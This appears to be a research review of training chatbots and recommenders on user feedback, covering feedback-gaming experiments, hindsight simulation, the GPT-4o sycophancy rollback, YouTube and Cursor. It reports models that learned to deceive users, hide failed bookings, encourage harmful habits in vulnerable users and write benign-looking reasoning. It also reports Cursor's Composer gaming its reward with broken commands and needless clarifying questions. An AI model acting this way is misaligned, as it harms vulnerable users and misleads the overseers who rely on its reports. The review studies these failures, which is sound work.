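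$$\ell(x,y)=\begin{cases}1-\sigma\big(\beta(\rho-z)\big)&\text{after a thumbs-up}\\[2pt]1-\sigma\big(\beta(z-\rho)\big)&\text{after a thumbs-down}\end{cases}\qquad \rho=\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how much more likely training has made this reply, and $z$ estimates the average of $\rho$ over the policy's own replies. Minimising the loss makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, relative to how far the policy has moved overall.

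Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model, which began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talks to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the openings.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers average the ratings in each conversation. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO trains the model on all its replies in those conversations.

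In a two-turn conversation, the first reply gets credit for the second rating too, so this is multi-step RLHF with a very short horizon. The four environments covered 28 topics and about 128,000 openings.

| Environment | Turns | What earns high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | 2 | Not mentioning that the booking failed | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
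| Action advice | 2 | The user tries something harmful and enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree with even extreme views |

The original model behaved well except in some cases of action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considers selling medication from her workplace. The trained model praises the plan and tells her how to avoid notice. Harm also increased in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

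In therapy talk, as in the case of Bob after his conversion, the user already wants something harmful, and myopic training teaches the model to provide it. In action advice, the model gets a higher rating by changing what the user does, but that rating comes only at the second turn, so a horizon of one reply would not have included it.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to reason privately before answering. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had never included such reasoning. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a developer who searched this reasoning for hostile plans would mostly have found expressions of concern for the user.

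### When one user in fifty is vulnerable

Few real therapy clients would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers divided the simulated users into two groups. Vulnerable users had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rated such encouragement highly. The other users had profiles suggesting independence and preferred good advice. The model received each user's profile as a memory of earlier conversations.

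Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The way training examples were selected may help explain why making the group this small did little to protect it. The published algorithm uses the top sixteenth (6.25%) of all conversations as positive examples. If vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could supply up to 32% of those examples. Real users who click less predictably would provide a weaker signal, but a large company would have many more conversations to train on.

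Describing a user as gullible might seem to tell the model whom to target, so the researchers tried other cues, with half the users vulnerable. In one test, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to target users who liked red more quickly than it had learned to target gullible ones. In another, the model had difficulty using subtle differences in the opening message in one turn but used them easily in two.

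In the most demanding test, conversations with vulnerable users and with other users began identically, so the model had to tell them apart from their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Asking a clarifying question relies on the same ability to learn about a user and adapt.

These error rates would matter more if vulnerable users were rare. With equal groups, about 79% of the harmful conversations involve a vulnerable user. If the same rates applied when 2% of users were vulnerable, that share would fall to about 7%, and most harmful replies would go to people who dislike them. Williams and colleagues expect the model's behaviour to depend on how common each group is. Their 2% result used informative profiles, and the test with identical openings used equal groups, so neither experiment covers vulnerable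 users who are both rare and hard to recognise.

### How telling users apart can do harm

An example with invented ratings illustrates the problem.

| Share of users | Rating of honest advice | Rating of encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8 | 2 |
| 2% | 4 | 9 |

A policy that treats everyone alike gets an average rating of 7.92 with honest advice and 2.14 with encouragement, so training favours honest advice. A policy that can recognise the smaller group averages 8.02 by encouraging only its members, which raises the average rating by about 1% but gives the harmful replies to the people most at risk.

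In the earlier 70/30 illustration, where each person's ratings reflected what was good for them, telling users apart roughly doubled the value they received over ten turns. Telling users apart prevents the reward model from blending different people's standards, but it can't correct a standard that rewards harm. Blending protects the 2% in this example only because most people want honest advice. If most users preferred flattery, a pooled reward would favour flattering everyone.

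Williams and colleagues consider paid labellers harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it. It can still learn tricks that work on labellers in general, but not ones tailored to one person's weaknesses.

Targeted harm is also hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even after training in which every user was vulnerable. The test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. When 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. At that rate, a random sample of 100 users would include only about two vulnerable ones.

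### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing in examples from two safety datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. This had little effect in therapy talk, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model was safer.

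They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. The four versions of this filter used a general instruction, written principles, a five-point harm scale, or the general instruction with the rejected conversations reused as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter missed much of this, although its input included the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

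Filtering failed for different reasons in different environments. In booking assistance and action advice, GPT-4o mini missed subtle steering, so harmful examples stayed in the data. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the trained model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones. This may be because users rated slightly indulgent replies above cautious ones, and training made the model more indulgent than any example left in the data. If so, removing the worst examples isn't enough when the more harmful of two acceptable replies still gets the higher rating.

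### Whether simulated ratings are good enough

One could object that Williams and colleagues programmed users to reward harmful replies and then found that the model produced them. They acknowledge that some scenarios are unrealistic. For instance, the booking tool always fails, and harmful actions lead to good experiences. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be.

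Their main reply is that only a small minority of real users would have to give such ratings. People might do so because they like hearing that they are right, rate a response before its harm appears, or fail to see what the chatbot did. This argument addresses how many users are vulnerable, but not how consistently they respond. The simulated users reliably favoured encouragement, whereas a distressed person might give ratings at random or not at all. In three of the four environments, the policy and the simulated user also started from the same model, so the policy may have learned to exploit that model's quirks.

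*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark with 1,000 multi-turn scenarios, acknowledges a similar limitation. Its simulated users may lack real people's unpredictable emotions and their ways of resisting manipulation.

Repeatedly training on vulnerable people would be expensive and ethically difficult, so Williams and colleagues instead point to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which included 150 hours of work by human evaluators. That study compared people's judgements with known correct answers before and after RLHF, and found that the trained models became better at convincing people of wrong answers. This supports the claim that RLHF can lead models to exploit real human judgement, but it doesn't test whether a model learns to single out vulnerable people.

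### Tests with newer models and real people

Newer models can also use a person's vulnerability against them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models secret sales goals and collected 619,600 replies to simulated customers. In one case, a customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

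Fourteen models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 of them used customers' distress or financial strain to do so. Among the nine open models, an explicit goal increased exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The models were following instructions, so the experiment shows that many can target vulnerable people, but not that user feedback would train them to do so.

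The same study gives another reason to doubt filters. Language models without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy in recognising exploitative sales pitches, while fine-tuned detectors reached 79%. Detection was less reliable for kinds of vulnerability missing from the training data.

Results can also vary a lot with the task. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a ranking of models on one task didn't carry over to others, and that the most extreme rates occurred only with prompts that explicitly permitted manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and how those tactics affected people's beliefs and behaviour. The distinction matters for training on feedback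 because a tactic earns reward only if it changes the rating.

### Judging after the consequences

The booking assistant gains by lying because the user rates it before trying to check in. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of problem with Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. A language model simulates what the user does after the conversation and what happens as a result, and the labeller rates the assistant only after seeing the result.

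Suppose the conversation leaves the user in a mental state $z$ and the world is in a state $s$ that the user can't fully observe. Let $U(s,z)$ be the expected value of what the user goes on to do. An immediate judgement and a hindsight judgement then estimate different quantities:

$$V_{\text{now}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

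The distribution $b$ is the user's belief about the world, and the chatbot can influence that belief. $P_W$ comes from a world model, a system that predicts outcomes, which doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input. If the chatbot falsely says a television has 8K resolution, the claim raises $V_{\text{now}}$ by making the user expect a better television. The claim affects $V_{\text{hindsight}}$ only by making the user more likely to buy the wrong one.

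Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and choosing online courses. The chatbot had access to the features of three options, and the user had to ask about them. True utility was 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the purchase failed the user's requirement. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The table gives results for shopping, with ratings and true utility both on a scale from −1 to 1.

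| Training of Llama 2 7B with PPO | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight simulated by the smaller model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, users were almost perfectly satisfied. But their average utility was −0.71, which means at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable.

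*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how the immediate-feedback training changed what Llama 3 8B told shoppers. The table shows how often the model claimed that a product had the feature the shopper wanted.

| Information given to the chatbot | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The information is missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
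| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to possible answers to estimate what it treated as true. These estimates had not become as inaccurate as its claims. The training had mainly made what the model told users depend less on what it treated as true.

In the RLHS human study, 200 people shopped with a chatbot trained on immediate or hindsight feedback. They rated it after deciding what to buy, and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met the requirement.

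| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely showed that one chatbot was much worse. This is good evidence that hindsight training can help real people when immediate feedback rewards false claims. But the participants were assigned requirements, read prepared replies and never received a product. Both chatbots had also learned from simulated labellers.

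### The labeller's view and the policy's horizon

RLHS lengthens the labeller's view, which is the period the labeller knows about before judging. This is different from lengthening the policy's horizon. If a chatbot recommends a television that arrives next week, immediate ratings added up over ten turns of conversation can't take its arrival into account, but a single rating given after it arrives can, even if the training covers only one reply.

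A longer reward horizon doesn't by itself teach a model to plan a conversation. If the simulated consequences contain only the user's actions, the model gets no credit for asking a question that helps it give a better answer later. If they also include the model's later replies, the hindsight score becomes an estimate of a Q-value, as in CollabLLM.

Feedback that takes a longer view can also bring back the incentives of a long horizon, through the mechanism that Carroll and colleagues described in recommender systems that developers repeatedly retrain on a long-term metric.

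A theorem in *RLHS* describes how seeing further ahead makes judgements more accurate. If the labeller sees $N$ steps of consequences and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference between two outcomes can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, this is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.13 after 40. The result assumes that the user's underlying preferences stay the same, so the bound doesn't cover errors caused by the conversation changing those preferences.

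In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension for two weeks to prompt eight people to rate their chatbot conversations immediately, and again when a later email seemed related. The ratings in each of the 71 pairs were 44 hours apart on average. Trust fell in 32 pairs and rose in eight, with an average drop of 0.38 points on a five-point scale ($p=0.045$). One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

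This is weak evidence of a general pattern. Only one of the five measures, trust, changed significantly, and five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23% of the time. The study shows that researchers can collect delayed ratings during ordinary use, but it didn't involve training a model on them.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on much shorter hindsight, the user's next message. If a user complains that the answer should have been only yes or no, the method gives the original model this complaint and checks which words of its earlier reply become less likely. Training then discourages those words. This can correct mistakes that users notice immediately, but a user who believes a false booking confirmation won't complain about it in the next message.

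### Where hindsight can fail

The world model can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, because its replies don't affect them. But the chatbot can still exploit those errors. If two courses are each worth 0.5 to a user but the world model scores one at 0.8, the chatbot gets more reward by recommending the overrated course to everyone.

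Replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own smaller model reduced utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. But these simulations mostly involved checking whether a product had a listed feature, which is much easier than predicting what happens to someone who stops taking medication. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over several stages.

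Hindsight can also leave out what would have happened after a different choice. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information before giving their second rating, so they would not have found out if the chatbot had wrongly told them that no product was suitable.

Finally, a later judgement may reflect the chatbot's influence. The formula for hindsight value corrects the user's beliefs about the outcome but keeps the user's preferences fixed. If a chatbot persuades someone that heavy drinking is part of a good life, that person may later approve of the advice. Hindsight then has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because the person judging the chatbot has been influenced by it. Even asking people for a second judgement can change their standards. One participant in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues said the repeated surveys had made them more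 suspicious of the chatbot's overly positive replies.

### What short conversations leave open

The feedback experiments show that a short horizon doesn't prevent manipulation or deception, at least with simulated users. They provide much less evidence about the effects of a longer horizon. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten timesteps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two. They attribute this to a weak training method. Their version of KTO gives the same label to every reply in a selected conversation, so credit assignment gets harder as conversations get longer.

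This result is therefore not evidence for or against Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues, under which influencing a person is the better strategy over a long enough horizon. The theorem also concerns permanent changes in a person's standards. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" partly because their environments seemed to involve exploiting flaws in a user's feedback more than changing the user in a deep or lasting way.

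The formal analysis suggests that a longer horizon could remove some of the behaviour found in these experiments but make other kinds of influence worthwhile. Lying about a booking, for instance, would earn the model less reward if training included the traveller's discovery that there is no booking. Separating these effects would require training the same model with the same simulated users at several horizons, using a method that works well at all of them. The users would also have to be able to change their standards and regret earlier choices.

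## Evidence from deployed chatbots and recommender systems

Companies that run chatbots and recommender systems can observe real people, sometimes for weeks, and several train on these observations. Simulated users can't provide this kind of evidence. But the companies rarely compare different reward horizons or publish their full reward formulas.

### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these chatbots more engaging without paying labellers, so they labelled replies by what users did next. One rule counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least $K$ more messages after it, and another did so unless the user pressed a button to get a different reply. The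 team also tried star ratings, but 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars, and reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model that the team had fine-tuned on novels. At every turn it generated four replies. The reward model, a version of GPT-2, used the end of the conversation to estimate how likely each reply was to earn the good label, and the app sent the reply with the highest estimate.

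For the first test, the researchers randomly assigned users to a chatbot with or without the reward model and counted the messages users sent per session over about twelve hours. Versions that beat the previous best went into a second test, which followed at least 10,000 new users in each group for thirty days. With 12 million training examples, reward models that predicted whether the user would continue made conversations 51% longer, and those that predicted retries made them 21% longer. A separate thirty-day test compared three prediction targets for the reward model. The table shows changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

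| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The target that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The gap in retention between the first two rows is about two standard errors, if the published margins are standard errors. Conversation length is therefore a doubtful substitute for retention, and whether either is good for the user is a separate question. The preprint also still has "X" as a placeholder for some results, and the 70% increase in length reported in its abstract is higher than any figure in its tables.

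Choosing replies in this way is not full multi-step RL, although the labels contain information about later turns. The reward model estimates

$$R(x,y)\approx P(\text{the user sends at least }K\text{ more messages}\mid x,y)$$

from conversations in which earlier versions of the system wrote the remaining replies. Picking the highest estimate improves on those versions once. The language model's weights stay the same, so it can't learn a strategy that its four samples never contain. Full multi-step RL would collect conversations with the improved chatbot, estimate the values again and repeat. Irvine and colleagues propose something close to this as future work, alternately updating the language model and the reward model on the latest chats. That would be the repeated retraining that Carroll and colleagues analyse.

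A system that plans only as far as the user's next message can still have a large effect on a long-term measure such as conversation length. If a user continues after each reply with a probability of 90%, conversations last ten turns on average. Raising that probability to 93.3% increases the average to fifteen turns, a gain of 50%.

### Hearts as a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained the language model itself, using the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot attach to about one reply in a thousand. A reward model predicted, from up to ten turns of conversation, whether the next reply would get a heart. The researchers combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, which they had fitted to the judgements of expert annotators, to train a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters.

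They then compared three versions in live use, with at least a million prompts each. Giving hearts a weight of 0.1, against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, increased the rate of hearts by 9.7%. A weight of 0.3 increased it by 28%, which at the usual rate means roughly 13 hearts per 10,000 replies instead of 10. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and the model became noticeably more "bubbly". Too much weight on hearts could also make it repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often send a heart when leaving a conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to associate hearts with goodbyes.

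The horizon here is one reply, but Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs-up as the reward signal partly because hearts predicted retention better. Users whose share of first-day replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This doesn't establish that producing more hearts makes people return, since people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often. The researchers did not train on retention directly, and they warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model.

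### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

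OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes less of the failure to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update added these ratings as an extra reward signal, changed how memory was used, and incorporated more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

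The checks before release failed much as they did in the simulated thumbs-up experiments. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response and released it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

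This is the clearest public case of immediate ratings from many users favouring behaviour that the developer then rejected. It also shows that an A/B test is a weak safeguard if it measures the same kind of approval that the training rewarded. We can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison that separates their effects.

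The case is even weaker evidence about the effect of a longer horizon. OpenAI describes its reinforcement learning as giving the model a prompt and rating the response, with no mention of later turns, and it reports no version trained with a longer reward horizon. A longer horizon might have discouraged the flattery or made it worse, depending on whether users tired of it or grew attached to it. Some people did become attached to GPT-4o, though not necessarily to the April version. According to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, were still using the model daily when OpenAI was about to retire it. Usage figures can't show whether these users had preferred it all along or whether it had changed what they wanted from a chatbot.

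In its first explanation, OpenAI also promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The company did not define long-term satisfaction or include it in the list of improvements in its longer account. It could be a training reward or a measure that staff consult before a release.

### Watch time on YouTube

Recommender systems have been trained on users' behaviour for longer than chatbots have. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the system that Carroll and colleagues later used as their example of short-sighted choices with a long-term target, the watch time of a whole session. The system's target seems to have been narrower. *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) gives it as the expected watch time per impression, or each time the site shows someone a video. According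 to *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), the engineers recorded how long the user watched each clicked video and trained a weighted logistic regression on the results.

The weighting counts each view by the minutes watched and each ignored impression once. Suppose the site shows a video 100 times and five people watch it for ten minutes each. The views then total 50 and the ignored impressions total 95. The model learns the odds, $50/95\approx0.53$, which is close to the true average of 0.5 minutes per impression. This target penalises clickbait that people abandon after a few seconds, but it doesn't count what they watch next. On this description, the 2016 system is a weak example of long-term optimisation through repeated retraining, although the argument still applies to systems that do predict a long-term metric.

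YouTube later adopted reinforcement learning with an explicitly longer horizon. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to choose from millions of videos and credited each recommendation with the user's activity over the following 4 to 10 hours. A recurrent neural network summarised the user's history as a list of numbers, $s_t$, which the policy used to choose the next recommendation.

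The team couldn't let a half-trained policy experiment on users, so it trained on logs of what earlier systems had recommended. This introduces a bias towards whatever those systems liked to show. In a simulation with ten items, where item $i$ gave a reward of $i$ and the old policy preferred the worst items, uncorrected training would choose the best item only 4.5% of the time. The correction gives each record a weight, according to how much more or less likely the new policy is to make the same choice:

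$$\nabla J(\pi)\approx\sum_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\,R_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad R_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{t'-t}r_{t'}$$

Here $\beta$ is the mixture of earlier policies and $r_{t'}$ is the reward from a later recommendation. If the earlier policies chose a video 10% of the time and the new policy would choose it 20% of the time, each record of that choice gets twice the weight.

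An exact correction would also multiply by a ratio for every later recommendation. Twenty ratios of 1.2 multiply to about 38, so a few records could dominate the training. Chen and colleagues therefore left the later ratios out. As a result, $R_t$ mostly measures what happens when the old systems make the later choices, as in the Chai study. However, YouTube's model kept training on new events less than a day after they occurred, so the estimates could catch up with the new policy. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on this work with a correction that covers several steps.

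In live tests, the basic correction did not significantly change watch time but increased the number of videos people viewed by 0.53%. A further version, which accounted for the site showing many videos at once, increased watch time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions against adding such gains together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. The tests also don't measure the effect of the horizon, since both groups in each test had the same reward. Chen and colleagues interpret more viewing as more enjoyment, but people may also watch more because they find it hard to stop.

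The system avoids one problem of pooled reward models. Although it learned a single policy from everyone's records, its reward for each recommendation was the recipient's later activity, so it did not need to infer whose standards applied. But adding up users' current reactions is close to maximising real-time reward, and creates the same incentive to make people easier to please.

### Simulated changes in preferences

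Researchers can't tell from YouTube's logs how a user would have judged the recommendations before those recommendations changed the user's tastes, but they can in a simulation, where they know the user's preferences at every step. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), earlier work by Carroll, simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what a recommender showed them. One version of the recommender maximised reward alone, while the other was also penalised for shifting preferences. The table gives the reward for each version under three sets of preferences.

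| Preferences used to judge | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the recommender produced | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial ones | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender earned 42% more by the standards it had produced in its users, but nothing by the standards they started with. A company that recorded only users' current reactions would see only the first row and wrongly choose the recommender without the penalty. The recommenders in this table trained with full knowledge of how users would change. Training on an estimate of those changes gave similar results, with scores in the first two rows of 6.40 and −1.24 without the penalty and 5.48 and 5.61 with it.

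The simulation shows that a recommender can learn to shift users' preferences when doing so increases reward, and that a penalty can prevent much of this shift with a moderate loss of reward. It can't show how strongly real recommendations change people, because the researchers chose how the simulated users would respond.

### Coding tools that learn from live users

The fastest published training loops belong to programming tools. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward, described by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion is worth

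$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the best policy makes a suggestion only when $p$ exceeds 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of showing more suggestions elsewhere in the code, which gives it a slightly longer horizon. Cursor deploys a new version and collects its data within two hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, they accept about as many suggestions as before but see far fewer unwanted ones.

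Cursor extended this approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Daily Dose of DS dates the method to March 2026. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version every five hours. Feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor chose live users because a simulated programmer is much harder to build than a simulated computer. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the difference, since adding a one-second delay at Chai shortened conversations by 3%.

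Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples with broken commands, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, the rate of edits would have fallen sharply. In the tax-form example, asking a question raised the reward because it led to a better answer. Composer's questions raised its reward whether or not they helped, so more clarifying questions don't prove that a model has learned to plan a conversation.

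Cognition, the company behind the Windsurf editor, reports a related practice in which it converts a measure of how users as a whole respond into a reward for individual training samples. Other long-horizon training in this industry doesn't involve live users. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes large-scale reinforcement learning on long programming problems in an environment that imitates users' tasks.

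### Whether multi-turn training on user feedback is now common

The published methods differ in whose judgement provides the reward and how far ahead it extends.

| System | Feedback | Horizon | Source of the reward | User history the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai | Continuing or retrying | Usually one or two further messages | Reward model pooled across users | The current conversation |
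| Meta AI | Hearts | One reply | Reward model pooled across users | The current conversation |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other signals | One reply, as OpenAI describes it | Apparently pooled across users | Memory of earlier chats |
| YouTube, 2018 | Clicks and viewing | 4 to 10 hours | Each user's own behaviour | Past recommendations and viewing |
| Cursor Tab | Accepting or rejecting | About one suggestion | Each user's own behaviour | The user's code |
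| Cursor Composer | Responses to edits and messages | Feedback within an hour, summing over turns not disclosed | Users' own responses | Not disclosed |

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues wrote that they were not aware of multi-turn RL on users' turn-by-turn feedback being common practice. Nothing in these accounts suggests that this has changed for general-purpose chatbots. Training on real users' reactions is now documented at several companies, but the two chatbot developers that describe reinforcement learning on such reactions, Meta and OpenAI, describe rewards for single replies. Cursor's Composer comes closest to an exception, but Cursor doesn't say whether it adds up rewards over several exchanges with a user. Cursor plans to train on longer tasks, where a user returns after several hours and judges the finished work, and is exploring models for particular organisations.

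Press reports suggest that OpenAI has used more feedback than its own accounts describe. In excerpts from a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, unnamed people involved in training say GPT-4o learned from comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day, a method they call "local user preference optimization". This feedback would still be on single replies and pooled across users. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the share of users who return daily and weekly became a key measure of success for ChatGPT.

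A company doesn't necessarily use its measures of a product's success as training rewards. But if managers choose between candidate models by how many users come back, they favour models that encourage return visits, even when each model was trained on single replies. This selection is much weaker than training because a company compares only a few candidates. We can only infer whether OpenAI chose models this way and whether any large developer now uses retention as a reward.

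Developers have been more open about giving chatbots access to users' histories. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's default model now draws on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. A chatbot with this information can tell users apart much better than one that reads only the current message, even if its reward model can't tell them apart. If developers also train it on those users' ratings, it has what the simulated chatbots needed to learn to treat vulnerable users differently. In its accounts of the rollback, OpenAI doesn't say whether the sycophancy was worse for vulnerable users.
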